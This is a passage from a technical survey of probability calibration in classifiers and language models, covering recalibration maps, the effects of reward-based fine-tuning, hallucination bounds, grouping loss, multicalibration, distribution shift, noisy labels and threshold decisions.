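The subtracted term estimates the variance of the observed frequency. Meteorologists had already used this correction. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with B distinct outputs, the correction reduces the number of cases needed for a given relative accuracy from order B to order √B.

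A test set may contain too few cases to check high confidences. Rahimi and colleagues note that more than 90% of a typical network's confidences on CIFAR-10 are above 0.9, so with ten equal-width bins they all fall into the top one. Bins with equal numbers of cases show more detail, but the error rate is still hard to estimate when there are few mistakes. If a classifier is right on all 1,000 held-out cases that get a confidence of 0.999, the data are still compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%, three times the stated 0.1%. Anyone who relies on the difference between 99% and 99.9% needs thousands of cases at that level.

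If the top label is correct on every calibration case, the loss has no minimum, as with separable training data, and the fitted temperature shrinks towards zero. Berta and colleagues prevent this by smoothing the labels slightly when they fit the temperature.

A fitted map can become inaccurate if the relationship between outputs and labels changes after the calibration set is collected. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) points out that temperature scaling has no way to adapt to shifted data. The old test scores can't reveal the change, so a developer has to label some recent cases. If a new fit has a lower loss on them than the old map, the old map is out of date. Kumar and colleagues recommend refitting then, since a map with few parameters needs few labels. By the k/(2n) rule, fitting a temperature to 100 recent cases adds only about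 0.005 nats of estimation error.

### What the repair guarantees

If κ were the best of all functions of the classifier's output, the corrected classifier would be calibrated on the distribution the held-out cases came from. A real κ falls short because its parameters have sampling error and because it is chosen from a limited family of functions.

Even with unlimited data, Platt scaling guarantees only mean and weak calibration, as defined by Van Calster and colleagues. The logistic regression on overlapping classes met both of these levels and was still miscalibrated. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee even a correct average prediction.

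Isotonic regression gives a stronger guarantee of calibration. It fits a step function in which the value of each step is the frequency of label 1 among the cases on that step, as in a leaf of a decision tree. With unlimited data, its output is therefore calibrated even if the true frequencies don't rise with the original prediction, though it then loses information by merging groups that a better map would keep separate. With limited data, a step based on twenty cases can easily be off by 0.1.

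A developer can check the correction by running the test again on the corrected classifier, with fresh cases and a more flexible map. If the loss falls further, the first map was too simple. If it doesn't, the remaining miscalibration is either small or of a kind the second map can't correct.

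## Checking the conditions for language models

A language model is a classifier with a very large set of labels. The input x is the text so far, and the label y is the next token. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy of these predictions over a large corpus and produces a base model, which companies then train further to make an assistant.

Pretraining meets the conditions for calibration better than most classifier training does. The loss is strictly proper, a deep network can compute many adjustments to its own output, and most of the text appears only once in training. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers usually watch the error rate and often keep training as the test loss gets worse.

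Whether this is enough to leave no gain from adjusting a base model's outputs is still a conjecture, so it needs testing.

### Recalibrating 45 public models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 base models with between 7 million and 73 billion parameters, from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. Each model predicted about 90,000 tokens in 96 recent web texts. The researchers then fitted four kinds of map to the predictions and scored them on texts they hadn't used for fitting. The maps received only the model's probabilities as input.

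| Map | What it changes | Largest drop in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token map | The probability of the most likely token, by Platt scaling; the other tokens keep their proportions | 0.04% (Pythia-12B) |
| Temperature scaling | All logits, by one factor | 0.04% (Pythia-160M) |
| Vector scaling | Each token's log probability, by its own scale and offset | 0.33% (Pythia-70M) |
| Small network | Any token's probability, depending on all the others | 0.23% (DataDecide, 7M) |

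The gains from the flexible maps were mostly smaller for larger models. Vector scaling lowered the loss of Qwen2.5-72B by only 0.02%, or about 0.0004 nats per token. If this map had removed all the miscalibration, m would be about 0.0004, and the bound √(m/2) would limit the model's average calibration error to 0.014. The classical bound, which uses the distance from the global optimum, limits it only to 0.43.

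But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that these gains are only lower bounds on miscalibration. Vector scaling has two parameters for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary, and many tokens occur too rarely in the 140 fitting texts for any map to learn to correct their probabilities. An earlier version of the small network, which lacked the later safeguards against overfitting, raised the loss of four of the seven Pythia models, in one case by more than a fifth.

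Models that predict single bytes avoid much of this difficulty because their vocabulary has only 256 entries. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a family of these models and tested each on about two million held-out bytes, again using a small network as the map. The ranges in the table cover four amounts of training data.

| Parameters (millions) | Drop in loss (thousandths of a bit per byte) |
|---|---|
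| 0.8 | 7.2–8.7 |
| 2.7 | 3.5–4.4 |
| 6.3 | 0.8–1.4 |
| 21 | 0.2–0.6 |
| 50 | 0.1–0.4 |
| 170 | 0.05–0.4 |

The gain from applying the map was at least 18 times smaller for the largest models than for the smallest. Larger models are also closer to the global optimum, but the gain shrank faster than that distance. For averaged groups of these models, the gain fell from about 0.6% of the estimated reducible loss at the smallest size to less than 0.1% at the largest. This is the study's best evidence that miscalibration nearly disappears while the model is still far from the optimum, although the models are tiny by current standards.

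Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the ECE of the most likely token for Pythia and Qwen, and found values between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100. With 90,000 predictions in 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.4 points from sampling noise alone.

### Grouping answers by meaning

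In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token such as A or B, so the token's probability is also the answer's probability. In an open-ended test, a model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Suppose the question is which planet has the most known moons, and a model gives these 50 answers.

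| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 16 | Saturn |
| It's Saturn | 8 | Saturn |
| The planet Saturn | 6 | Saturn |
| Jupiter | 10 | Jupiter |
| It's Jupiter | 4 | Jupiter |
| The planet Jupiter | 2 | Jupiter |
| Uranus | 4 | Uranus |

Of the 50 answers, 30 mean Saturn, so the confidence is 0.6, although the most common wording makes up only 32% of the answers. With so few samples, the standard error of this confidence is about 0.07. Saturn is the correct answer. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among all questions where the most common meaning has a share of 0.6, that meaning is correct 60% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence.

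Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated over meanings. Suppose that on questions where the model gives its largest group of answers a probability of 0.6, that group is correct only half the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording in the group by 2/3, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the confidence to 0.5 and the cross-entropy by 0.020 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is confidence calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. This is the theorem about local loss optimality with meanings as the labels. It applies to language models because the cross-entropy of an answer is the sum of the cross-entropies of its tokens, which pretraining minimises.

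A language model produces one token at a time, so to make Saturn less likely, it has to change the probability of the first word. This is difficult because a first word like "It's" can lead to either Saturn or Jupiter. Let g be the probability that the answer will mean Saturn, given that the model has produced a particular word. The adjusted probability of that word is proportional to its old probability times 1 − g/3.

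| First word | Old probability | g | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 0.32 | 1 | 0.27 |
| It's | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| The | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Jupiter | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uranus | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |

The adjustment is easy if the network can compute g, and hard otherwise. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the new probabilities from the old probabilities, g, and the confidence. They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated over meanings when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to answer, even if it can't predict which answer is correct. The proof shows only that such a circuit exists, so it is still a conjecture that training finds it.

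### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this prediction on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question.

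| Model | Short answer or sentence | Chain-of-thought (maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. This fits the theory, since a model that is often wrong can still predict the distribution of its own answers.

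With chain-of-thought, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. The underconfidence comes partly from how the researchers measure confidence. If 35 of 50 attempts at a GSM8K problem end in the same number and the rest are scattered, the confidence is 0.7. But the most common number is almost always correct, so the accuracy at that confidence is close to 100%. When someone takes a majority vote over several attempts, the winning answer is therefore more likely to be correct than its share of the votes. The same base models were calibrated on the same maths problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter isn't the cause.

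A further experiment tested the explanation. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small set of extra trainable weights and trained these to predict each model's distribution of final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models that learned this well were also well calibrated. The exceptions were the chain-of-thought models and the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the explanation but doesn't exclude others, because there were only 15 combinations of model and style, and chain-of-thought accounts for most of the contrast.

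The method takes a lot of compute because it needs dozens of answers to every question. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect worse calibration on questions unlike typical pretraining text, such as those in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

### Why training on rewards is different

Most people use models that have had further training after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early and influential illustration of how this can affect calibration. Its two calibration diagrams for multiple-choice questions, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints, show that the base model was well calibrated and that the model was much less so after reinforcement learning.

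A reward of 1 for each correct answer has the same flaw as the absolute error, which isn't a proper loss. Suppose Saturn is the correct answer to 60% of similar questions and Jupiter to the other 40%. If a model answers Saturn with probability q and Jupiter otherwise, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1 rather than at 0.6. The theorems about calibration therefore don't apply.

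In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the three-planet example, suppose the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08 match how often each answer is correct. With β = 0.1, the probability of Saturn rises from 0.6 to 0.97, although the model has learned nothing new about planets.

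Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. Its loss is still a cross-entropy, but the prediction is which answer the rater prefers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that this loss depends only on how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. If raters always prefer the same answer, the loss keeps falling as this relative probability grows, just as it does in logistic regression on separable data.

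Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy on example answers, so it should harm calibration less. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated than the version trained further with DPO. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it isolates the effect of the training method better than a comparison between different companies' models would.

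Xie and colleagues tried the reverse, starting from a version of Qwen3-4B already trained with reinforcement learning. For classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives averages over seven tasks. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method.

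| Further training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 |

ECE fell in all three cases. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, since the models remained overconfident. The experiment is good evidence that cross-entropy training can repair calibration, but weaker evidence that rewards damage it, because the starting model was already miscalibrated. The fine-tuning data also came from the same seven tasks, so the ECE of 0.034 may not hold for other tasks.

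In one application, the repair let developers control how often the model looked up documents, which it did whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

### Calibrated models that state falsehoods

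A calibrated language model can still produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that it must do so for some kinds of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. The training data give no information about these birthdays, so any date the model produces is wrong with probability 364/365. The model could answer "I don't know", but if it did so much more often than the training text does, it would no longer match the distribution it was trained to predict.

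*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, W the number of possible wrong answers and N the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

δ is the miscalibration at a single threshold. Pretraining should make it small, because otherwise rescaling would lower the loss. With s = 0.2 and W = 364, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ for a hundred million examples and at least 0.08 − δ for a million.

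The false birthdays are consistent with the model's probabilities. A calibrated model correctly gives each date a probability of about 1/365, but a reader who sees only the sampled date, in a fluent sentence, can't tell that its probability was so low.

The bound doesn't make all hallucinations inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in this sense. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a base model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, such as references to well-known books, or to make mistakes in arithmetic.

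### Putting a proper score into the reward

Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer. On those nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering then gains 0.5 points on average if the model is right 95% of the time, and loses 1 point on average if it is right 80% of the time. The expected score for answering is positive exactly when the probability of being right is above t.

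A single target checks only whether the model is on the correct side of one threshold. A small extension rewards calibration at every level. Multiply the score by 1 − t, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, so that an answer earns y − t points, where y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Let the model state a confidence c, draw t at random between 0 and 1, and count the answer only if t is below c. The average score is

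∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2 = ½ · [y − (y − c)²]

Apart from the factor of ½, this is the usual reward for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence c. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is ½ · [p² − (c − p)²]. The model maximises this score by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating c = p. Reinforcement learning with this reward would favour both accuracy and calibration.

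Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy would sometimes reward an obviously false answer more than one that might be correct. If an answer has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, its best possible expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while an obviously false answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get a reward of 0. Squared error avoids this because the best possible expected reward is then p², which always rises with p.

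A reward of this kind calibrates the model's stated confidence but not the probabilities it uses to choose words, which could still become extreme. Xie and colleagues suggest future research on reinforcement learning that preserves calibration, for example through an extra term in the objective.

### Small errors over long texts

The token-level tests use human text as the input at every step. When a model writes a long text, it continues from its own earlier output, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

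Pinsker's inequality bounds the worst case. If a model's divergence from the true distribution averages ε nats per token, its divergence over t tokens is εt. The total variation distance between the model's distribution over t-token texts and the true one is therefore at most √(εt/2). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.5 at 50 tokens and reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, at 200. Qwen2.5-72B has an estimated reducible loss of about 0.37 nats per token, so for this model the bound is uninformative for texts of six tokens or more.

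Researchers check calibration by comparing the average entropy of a model's predictions with its loss, which are equal for a calibrated classifier. If the text a model generates resembles human text, the average entropy of its predictions during generation should also equal its loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that this equality fails for GPT-2 and an older kind of network. The entropy rose as the generated text grew longer.

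*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the comparison with 19 base models of up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the loss per token on human text stayed constant or fell slightly, while the entropy on the models' own text kept rising.

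Larger models did little better on prose. The difference between entropy and loss shrank roughly as N^(−0.05), where N is the number of parameters, so making a model ten times as large reduces the difference by only 11%. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the difference.

Cao and colleagues suggest an explanation that, like the one for false birthdays, depends on things that appear only once in training. In their simplified model, a text goes off course when the language model produces a token it saw only once. If the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, the chance of producing such a token falls like m^(1/α − 1) as the number m of training tokens grows. For the two kinds of prose, α is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, close to the measured value. Cao and colleagues acknowledge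 that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Commercial models nevertheless write long, coherent texts, partly because developers usually sample at a lower temperature or exclude unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduce entropy but raise the loss on human text. Someone who reads probabilities from a model at such a setting can't rely on the base model's calibration.

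In theory, applying a temperature to the probability of the whole text, instead of to each token, would correct the entropy without raising the loss. The temperature that minimises the loss also makes the entropy equal the loss. But rescaling these probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts, which is far too large to compute. This fits the account by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which training removes only the errors that the model can easily correct as it generates text.

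Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient correction exists if one can train a model to predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token, but their procedure is too slow to use. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) estimate this entropy by sampling a few steps ahead for only the most promising tokens. On stories, summaries and school maths, their method outperformed the usual ways of excluding unlikely tokens.

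## What a calibrated classifier can still get wrong

If a calibrated classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, then 80% of the patients with that prediction have the disease. But this patient's own risk may not be 80%, the figure may be wrong for men or for women, and it may not hold in another hospital. If the classifier is only approximately calibrated, it may not be safe to treat everyone above a chosen threshold.

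### Different risks behind the same prediction

The coarse predictor gives 0.8 to both A and B, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. Researchers call the resulting loss grouping loss. It is the "discarded information" part of the population loss. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same prediction, averaged over all predictions:

GL(f) = E[(P(y = 1 | x) − P(y = 1 | f(x)))²]

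The grouping loss is 0.01 for the coarse predictor. In a more extreme example from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), a calibrated classifier always predicts 0.5, although every true probability is 0.9 or 0.1. Its grouping loss is 0.16.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that high accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. The coarse predictor, for example, is as accurate as one that outputs the true probabilities.

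Nobody can compute the grouping loss directly, because the true probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort the cases into bins by prediction. Within each bin, they use half of the cases to fit a small decision tree that splits the bin by features, then use the other half to compare how often the label occurs in each leaf.

For example, a bin might contain 200 cases from the second half of the data, split evenly between two leaves with label frequencies of 0.88 and 0.72. Both are 0.08 away from the overall frequency of 0.80, so the variance between the leaves is 0.0064. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0007, and subtracting it leaves 0.0057. The method also subtracts the variance caused by slight differences between the predictions in a bin.

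The result is only a lower bound because the risk can also vary within a leaf. For the coarse predictor, the result would be the full 0.01 if the tree separated A from B and C from D, but zero if it split on an irrelevant feature.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to 15 pretrained image classifiers. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. Isotonic regression calibrated one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, overall, but the network remained strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. The split seemed to depend on how realistic an image was or on the type of rendition.

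On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the researchers found little or no grouping loss using the same method. They also fine-tuned BART, a language model, to recognise five topics, and found grouping loss on five new topics but no evidence of it on the original five. Grouping loss therefore seems to be worse on data unlike the training data, although a lower bound near zero can't prove that it is absent.

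Ordinary recalibration can't separate A from B. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) instead recalibrates separately within regions of the input space. The new prediction is the frequency of the label given both the old prediction and the region. This keeps the classifier calibrated and lowers the grouping loss by the average variance of the new predictions among cases that shared an old prediction. If the regions separate A from B and C from D, the coarse predictor's grouping loss falls from 0.01 to zero.

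However, smaller regions need more data. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees. A tree with a single leaf had no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. Another tree had a lower grouping loss of 0.12, but its calibration loss was 0.29, so its total loss was higher.

Barbera and colleagues avoid fixed regions by comparing each prediction with the label frequencies among similar inputs. They train a network to reduce the difference. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average local error by 36% and the largest by about 64%.

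Even a classifier with no grouping loss is limited by what its input contains. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month using only its price and floor area. Houses with the same price and floor area can have very different chances of selling because they are in different locations, so the best prediction from these two features is an average over locations.

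### Groups with opposite errors

Averaging can also hide errors that affect whole groups of people. The classifier below predicts a risk of 0.3 or 0.7 for each of 600 patients.

| Prediction | Group | Patients | Patients with the disease | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Women | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Men | 200 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | Women | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | Men | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |

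Of the 400 patients with a prediction of 0.3, 120 have the disease, as do 140 of the 200 with a prediction of 0.7. The classifier is therefore calibrated overall, but its predictions are 0.1 too low for women and 0.1 too high for men. A hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 35% would fail to treat 200 women whose risk is 40%.

Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). In a later, more general form, a classifier is multicalibrated up to an error γ if

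|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every function c in a chosen family

Each c takes values between −1 and 1 and picks out a group. If c is 1 for women with a prediction of 0.3 and 0 for everyone else, the left side is 0.1 times those women's share of the patients, or 0.033. If c is 1 for women and −1 for men, the left side is 0.1. If the functions c depend only on f(x), the condition is ordinary calibration.

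The definition weights each error by the size of the group, so it limits errors in small groups less strictly. A prediction that is wrong by 0.5 for 1% of patients adds only 0.005 to the total error.

#### When minimising the loss is enough

Liu and colleagues conclude from their bound on the calibration gap that ordinary training achieves calibration by group if the model is flexible enough, there is enough training data, and the features approximately reveal the group.

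The last condition can fail even at the global optimum. If the patients' records contain nothing related to their sex, the classifier in the table could be P(y | x) itself. Its loss is 0.024 nats higher than that of a classifier that also takes the patient's sex as input. With this excess as e′, the earlier bound √(e′/2) limits the average gap to 0.110, and the actual average gap is 0.1.

The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, the same argument bounds the average gap by √(e′/(2s)). Liu and colleagues prove a version with twice this constant. An excess loss e′ of 0.005 nats limits the gap to 0.05 for the whole population, 0.16 for a group of 10%, and 0.5 for a group of 1%.

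In their census experiment, logistic regression was close to calibrated for groups defined by age, education or working hours, and for combinations of race and gender. Most of these groups are large and well described by the features, so the experiment tests calibration under favourable conditions.

A classifier can be calibrated within each group and still make errors more often in one group than another. If the classifier in the table gave each group its correct risks, its average prediction would be 0.46 for healthy women and 0.28 for healthy men, because the disease is more common among women. Liu and colleagues show that a nearly optimal classifier must generally have a gap like this when base rates differ and the outcome is uncertain. They connect this to a 2016 dispute about a score for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that the score had different false positive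 rates for black and white defendants. Its developers replied that it was calibrated by race, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that doesn't require the network to be near the global optimum. The result concerns a classifier network with n units and all groups that a smaller network, with k units, can identify from the input and the prediction.

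Their proof applies the local loss optimality argument to adjustments that also depend on the input. If some c has a correlation β with the errors, an adjustment lowers the squared error by at least β², and a network with k + 2 more units can compute the adjusted prediction. A network of the original size can therefore have both a large β and a nearly minimal loss only if adding k + 2 units would substantially lower the minimum loss. Because squared error lies between 0 and 1, this can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

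For any α > 0 and for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every network whose population loss is within ε of the minimum for its size is multicalibrated up to an error of √(α + ε). With k = 1,000, α = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the error is at most 0.1, except at up to 100,200 sizes. Lowering the error bound to 0.01 raises the possible number of exceptions to about ten million. A suitable penalty on the number of units removes the exceptions, and a similar result holds for cross-entropy.

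The theorem assumes that training nearly minimises the population loss, a condition that developers can't verify. It also doesn't cover groups that can't be identified from the input. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free" from optimising a network, and they don't claim that the theorem applies to stochastic gradient descent.

The experimental evidence on multicalibration is mixed. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran 40,000 experiments with 10 models on 8 datasets. They found that models that were calibrated without correction also tended to be relatively multicalibrated, and that correcting for groups could help uncalibrated models. In the experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), however, models often weren't multicalibrated until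 they were post-processed.

A developer with a short list of groups can test calibration separately in each, but searching a large family of groups is much harder. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given classifier's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a new multicalibrated classifier. It also cites a result that reaching an error of γ takes on the order of 1/γ³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

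### When the population changes

Calibration describes a classifier together with a population. Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of label 1 among cases with prediction v are

P(y = 1 | v) / P(y = 0 | v) = [P(v | y = 1) / P(v | y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a screening programme adopts a hospital's calibrated classifier, and the base rate is 50% at the hospital but 10% in the programme, the same drop as in the earlier clinic example. If sick people look the same to the classifier in both places, and so do healthy people, only the prior odds change, from 1 to 1/9. The true odds in the programme are therefore a ninth of the predicted odds.

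| Prediction | Frequency in the hospital | Frequency in the screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The classifier hasn't changed, but among people with a prediction of 0.8, four in five had the disease in the hospital and fewer than one in three have it in the screening programme.

A change in the mix of patients can also break calibration, as it did for the coarse predictor. In the example with men and women, if women made up 80% of the patients with a prediction of 0.3, the frequency of the outcome among those patients would rise to 0.36. A classifier calibrated within each group would remain calibrated after this change.

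Inputs far from the training data are harder to correct for. Heiss and colleagues explain that a classifier can be calibrated on average while being underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. They simulated this with an ensemble, a set of networks whose predictions are averaged. The networks learned the probabilities well for inputs between −7 and 7, where the ensemble was slightly underconfident. Outside that range, the ensemble was overconfident because its networks disagreed too little.

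A single temperature can't correct both errors. JUCAL uses one number to scale each network's logits and another to scale the disagreement between networks, choosing both by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data. On text-classification tasks, it lowered cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. It can respond to an unfamiliar input only if the networks disagree about it, so it helps little when they all make the same mistake.

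### When the labels are wrong

A classifier learns to predict the labels in its data, which may differ from the truth. Suppose the doctors who label medical images miss 20% of the diseased cases and wrongly mark 5% of the healthy ones as diseased. If 60% of the images with some prediction show the disease, the recorded frequency is

0.8 · 0.6 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.5

If doctors label 50% of similar cases positive when the true frequency is 60%, a classifier trained perfectly on their labels predicts 0.5 for those cases. A calibration test that uses labels from the same doctors would show no error.

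Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study this problem in general. Let a be the probability that an annotator marks a healthy case as positive, and b the probability that the annotator marks a diseased case as positive. If these probabilities don't depend on the prediction, then

recorded frequency = a + (b − a) · true frequency

More cases make the estimate of the recorded frequency more precise but don't bring it closer to the true frequency. A majority vote may help only partly. If three doctors with the error rates above make independent mistakes, the recorded frequency in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If they all miss the same cases, it stays at 0.50.

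Recalibrating on such labels can make predictions worse. In this example, a correct prediction of 0.6 would appear overconfident, and recalibration would lower it to 0.5. Hanada and Futami correct for this by replacing each label A with (A − a)/(b − a). Here a positive label becomes 1.27 and a negative one −0.07. With equal numbers of each, the new labels average 0.6, the true frequency.

The correction requires a and b, which are usually unknown. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate them when two annotators label every case. They split the cases into a group with high predictions and a group with low predictions, and record how often each annotator gives a positive label in each group and how often both do. These six frequencies determine the four error probabilities and the two base rates, provided the base rates differ and the annotators do better than chance.

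In partly simulated experiments, the corrected ECE closely followed the ECE computed from clean labels, while recalibrating on uncorrected labels sometimes made the true calibration worse. But the method assumes that annotators make independent mistakes and are equally reliable at every prediction. Both assumptions are doubtful for ambiguous images, which are difficult for every annotator.

Language models reproduce errors in their training text. If 30% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same misconception, a model calibrated on such texts gives that misconception a probability of 30%.

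### Decisions at a threshold

Real classifiers are at best approximately calibrated, and a small calibration error can matter a lot to someone whose decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two equally common kinds of day.

| Forecast | Frequency of rain | Decision at a 50% threshold | Result |
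|---|---|---|---|
| 50.01% | 0 | Take an umbrella | Always wrong |
| 49.99% | 1 | Leave it at home | Always wrong |

Like the nudged predictor earlier, these forecasts are very close to a calibrated constant, so their smooth calibration error is tiny. But someone who trusts them makes the wrong decision every day, and would be right half the time by tossing a coin instead.

The ECE does reveal the problem, at 0.5001. If the payoffs of a decision lie between 0 and 1, trusting the predictions lowers the average payoff by at most twice the ECE, compared with acting on the frequencies behind them. Hartline and colleagues state this bound without the factor of 2, but their umbrella example requires it, since the person's average payoff is 0 and could be 1. However, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that no efficient method can estimate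 ECE in general from predictions and labels alone, whereas smooth calibration error is easy to estimate.

Hartline and colleagues repair the predictions by adding random noise. In the umbrella example, adding a random number between −1 and 1 percentage points makes the two forecasts almost indistinguishable. The ECE falls from 0.50 to about 0.01, and the person makes the right decision 49.5% of the time. This is nearly as good as acting on the constant forecast of 50%, but much worse than reversing every decision, which would always be right.

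More noise hides small differences between predictions better, but it makes each prediction less accurate. If the original predictions are an average distance ε from calibrated ones, noise of size σ causes an error of order σ + ε/σ. This error is smallest, of order √ε, when σ is about √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that this method achieves an ECE and a decision loss of order √ε, and that no other post-processing method can guarantee a better order.

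Their guarantee compares the noisy predictions with calibrated predictors close to the original. Gopalan and colleagues extend it to nearby predictors that aren't calibrated and to post-processed versions of them, as long as these predictors also receive noise before post-processing. The possible loss depends on the smooth calibration error and the distance to the other predictor, and they show that this dependence can't be improved in general.

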